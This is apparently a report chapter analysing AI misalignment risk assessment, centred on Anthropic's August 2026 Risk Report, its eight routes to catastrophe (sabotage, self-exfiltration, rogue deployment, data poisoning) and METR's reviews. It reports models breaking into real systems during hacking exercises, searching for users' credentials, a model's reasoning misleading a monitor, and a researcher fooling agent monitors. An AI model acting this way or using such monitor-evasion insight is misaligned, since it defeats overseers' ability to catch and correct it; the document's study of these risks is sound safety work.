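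A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when all of that reasoning is visible. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

### From minor misbehaviour to severe misbehaviour

Minor misbehaviour is frequent enough to measure, so it would be useful if it predicted severe misbehaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it does. As with near misses and crashes, the prediction works only if minor and severe misbehaviour have the same causes.

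The Astra simulation offers some support. Sol had one severe case for every 144 minor ones. Applying that ratio to Astra's minor cases gives a forecast of 51 severe ones, and Astra had 34. The forecast is fairly good, but it relates two neighbouring grades of misbehaviour on the same tasks. Neither model had any severity-4 cases, so there is no ratio for predicting those.

Before Anthropic discovered its incidents, it had published milder examples of the same two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. These examples were an accurate warning of the kind of misbehaviour to expect, but Anthropic says its tests before release did not reveal that misbehaviour as severe as the incidents was present.

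How often a model causes severe harm also depends on how often it has the opportunity. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other incidents as bad as these four, which involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. Yet when Anthropic recreated an exercise with a configuration error and no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The average is low mostly because such dangerous circumstances rarely arose. A company that gives its agents impossible tasks and open internet access every day would see a much higher rate from the same model.

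Frequent minor misbehaviour is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but a clean record is weak evidence that a model can be trusted. A car that often brakes late will do so whether or not engineers are watching. A model that was deliberately hiding its aims would avoid minor offences that might expose it, so it could have a cleaner record than any other model. Anthropic found no sign of hidden aims in the four incidents, in which the models were still trying to complete the exercises they had been given. It has since added tests that use hacking exercises with no permitted solution, and thinks other gaps in its testing probably remain.

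## Judging residual misalignment risk by structured argument

No feasible number of clean tests can show that an AI model will practically never cause a catastrophe. A developer that wants to use the model anyway has to argue that the danger is small. It lists the ways a catastrophe could happen, gives reasons for thinking each one unlikely, and combines these judgements into an overall rating. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example.

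The argument covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model known only as Model 2. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that falsified safety research would not kill anyone directly, but it might lead its developer to trust a dangerous successor.

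### Eight routes and three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic lists eight routes by which this could happen:

- A model holds back effort across safety research in general.
- It sabotages particular safety research projects.
- It plants flaws in code that a later misaligned model could exploit.
- It corrupts the data that developers use to train later models.
- It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
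- It keeps running inside the company without permission.
- It undermines research at other large AI developers.
- It undermines decisions in major governments.

The total risk has three parts. The first is misalignment that arises by accident in training and does harm by a listed route. The second is accidental misalignment that does harm by a route missing from the list. The third is misalignment that a person or an AI system engineered on purpose. Anthropic argues that the second and third risks are low, and spends most of its effort on the first.

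It divides that first part by what its staff know. Misalignment is "known" if they have reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

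Anthropic's ratings of the factors are all in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | Included in the previous column | Low |

Known misalignment gets a low rating for harm because the models' observed misbehaviour, though worrying, seemed to come from trying too hard to complete a task.

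Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is unlikely. Its earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed none. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. Its ordinary training methods seem unlikely to produce misalignment that stays hidden until a model is in use. Finally, its behavioural tests found none. Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on the first and last arguments, "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the others, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

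The case for the safeguards is mainly that a model would probably have to misbehave many times to do catastrophic harm, often where Anthropic monitors its work, and staff would need to catch it only once to respond. If each of ten attempts had an independent 30% chance of detection, Anthropic would have a 97% chance of catching at least one.

### Words without numbers

None of these ratings has a numerical range. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz doesn't think a strict definition separates "very low" risk from "low" or "medium".

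Anthropic's February *Risk Report* gives a rough figure for severity. The sabotage that most concerns the company could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. Suppose that likelihood is otherwise 10%, so the sabotage would raise it to 15%. If "very low" means a 1% chance of such sabotage, the model adds one chance in 2,000 of a global catastrophe, and if it means one in a million, the model adds one in 20 million. A regulator whose limit lay between those two figures couldn't tell from the rating whether Anthropic met it.

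Other fields have assigned numerical ranges to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Neither scale would suit catastrophes, for which 10% would be an enormous risk, so AI developers would need one with much finer steps near zero. Even then, multiplying three factors that each span a tenfold range would give a product that spans a thousandfold range.

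Imprecise wording can also obscure a trend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. The February 2026 rating for Claude Opus 4.6 was almost identical. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers could tell that the risk had grown, but not whether it had grown by 10% or tenfold.

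### Why the rating rose to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. These included the hacking exercises in which its models broke into real systems.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could not have rated the overall risk below "low", because it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

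The incidents also weaken the argument that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a July search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed a fourth from January. The company found that one in August while assembling records for METR. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

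The models had not hidden what they were doing. Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning, including its correct conclusion that publishing the malicious package would be a real attack if the environment were real. Nobody at Anthropic acted on it in time, and a model that nobody is monitoring doesn't need to be good at deception to avoid being stopped.

In Anthropic's defence, all four incidents happened in exercises that one outside partner had built and wrongly configured, whereas the argument about safeguards mostly concerns the models' everyday work inside the company. Anthropic later searched much more widely and found nothing else as severe. But the partner's error and the delay in finding it were both surprises, and a rating of "very low" would have made little allowance for them.

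### The assumption that carries the argument

The first of Anthropic's eight main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods staff use to oversee them. A model with such capabilities could plan without revealing the plan in its written reasoning, disguise harmful actions as ordinary work, or misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do poorly on tests of these skills.

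Nearly all the factors in the formula depend on this claim, though it isn't one of them. Anthropic infers from clean records that earlier models weren't pervasively misaligned, that the new ones aren't either, and that its safeguards would catch an attempt at serious harm. Each inference assumes that misbehaviour would leave visible signs. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of the other claims fail too. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that they recognise tests more often.

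An example with invented numbers shows how much one shared assumption can matter. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a model lacks strong covert capabilities, and estimates the risk from unknown pervasive misalignment in both cases:

| Factor | Model lacks covert capabilities | Model has them | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that misalignment exists | 2% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Probability that it would cause a catastrophe if unchecked | 10% | 50% | 12% |
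| Probability that safeguards fail | 25% | 90% | 28% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.05% | 9% | 0.5% |

An assessor who treated the assumption as certain would report a risk of 0.05%. Allowing for a 5% chance that the assumption is false raises the risk tenfold, to 0.5%, and about 90% of that total comes from the case where it is false.

A more careful assessor might allow for the doubt in each factor separately. Multiplying the three averages in the last column gives 0.1%, which is still five times too low because it treats errors in the factors as independent, when all three are wrong in the same circumstances. Even if the model posed no risk when the assumption was true, the assessor would have to put the chance that the assumption was false at about one in 90,000 to bring the risk down to one in a million.

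Anthropic rates it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would contain unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz objects that misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown has already escaped every check that should have revealed it, so there is little reason to expect the next check to work. The 97% chance of catching one of ten sabotage attempts has the same problem, because a monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage will miss every attempt of that kind.

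Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true over time. The evidence for it comes mainly from tests, but a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and conceal them. GPT-6 Astra occasionally succeeded at sabotage without being noticed, which is also a warning, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's models can do the same.

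### Compared with the sum over triggering conditions

Anthropic's breakdown has the same structure as the bound that Putze and colleagues proposed for automated cars. Both multiply the probabilities along each path to harm and add the results, and both include only the paths that have been listed.

Neither formula requires the factors to be independent. The bound for cars uses conditional probabilities, and Anthropic's formula is also correct if the harm and the failure rate of the safeguards are those that apply when the misalignment in question is present. Engineers can obtain such figures for a car by driving it into low sun and counting how often it fails. Anthropic can train deceptive models and test its safeguards on them, but it can't know how closely those models resemble a deceptive model it has failed to detect.

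Routes missing from the list are another problem. Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient because it looked hard for other routes and believes it has good reasons to think each of the eight is unlikely or containable. Lists of triggering conditions for automated cars are incomplete too, but testers can estimate from their records how often a new condition will turn up. An AI developer has no such record of routes to catastrophe.

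Mowshowitz uses an idea from machine learning to explain why the eight routes are weak evidence about other dangers. Developers judge a model on examples it did not see in training, because it may have memorised the ones it did see. Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight routes in mind, so good performance against them doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against a danger nobody foresaw. The hacking incidents were an unplanned trial of this kind. They were far from catastrophic, but breaking into outside companies during a test wasn't one of the eight routes, and Anthropic's safeguards neither prevented the break-ins nor promptly revealed them.

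Mowshowitz also doubts the division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it is highly confident that it isn't being tested, or when it has the chance to gain a great deal. Such a model could behave well throughout training and testing, then badly in the situations that matter most. If so, context-dependent misalignment may be more dangerous than the pervasive kind, because it is harder to find.

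### Stating confidence in the argument itself

When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument is mistaken may matter more than the figure it produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using safety assessments for particle colliders as their example. If H is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(H) = P(H|A) · P(A) + P(H|not A) · P(not A).

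A safety argument usually gives an estimate only of P(H|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so lowering the original estimate would hardly change the total.

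Safety cases for AI usually end with a yes-or-no claim, for example that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how much confidence a developer should have in such a claim in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*. They worked through an argument that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found that numerical confidence was hard to establish, but that trying to estimate it could improve the safety case.

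They also propose having language models play a panel of experts who estimate confidence in the basic claims and then revise their estimates. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but simulated experts' estimates can differ widely from those of human experts, as they did in the ransomware study.

A more immediately useful proposal is to rank the possible objections to a safety case, so that developers investigate the most important ones first. In the invented example above, halving the doubt about covert capabilities would cut the total risk by about 45%, while halving the chance of misalignment in a model without them would cut it by only about 5%. The doubt about covert capabilities would therefore rank first, and the estimates could be quite inaccurate without changing that.

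Confidence can also fall as models improve. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in model capabilities. A single word for the overall risk can't show whether a developer has good evidence that the danger is small or evidence too poor to tell how large it is.

### What outside reviewers could check

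Readers outside Anthropic can follow its reasoning but can't check much of the evidence. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with varying levels of access.

Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the 2025 pilot report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also saw an unredacted assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that assessment generally clear about its evidence but thought further analysis would improve it in places. METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

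METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report when reviewing the August misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, concludes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

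This agreement adds only limited support, because reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its logic but can't discover that a test missed something. If Anthropic is wrong about covert capabilities, Jurkovic and colleagues were reasoning from the same misleading evidence. They expect the terms of review to change in future, since Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

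When METR reviewed the August section on automated research, it had far more access, including to a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold that would oblige Anthropic to act, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

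METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Periodic assessments of a whole company cover dangers that pre-release reviews can miss, because an agent can do harm inside the company long before its release. The report focused on rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. The pilot found that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. It did not cover more indirect ways of undermining human control. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

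One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misaligned model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. METR (2026) reported in June that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, which have to do much of their planning in writing. That is reassuring only as long as models lack strong covert capabilities. If a model could plan an attack without writing it down, the monitors could not see its planning, just as they could not see the researcher's.
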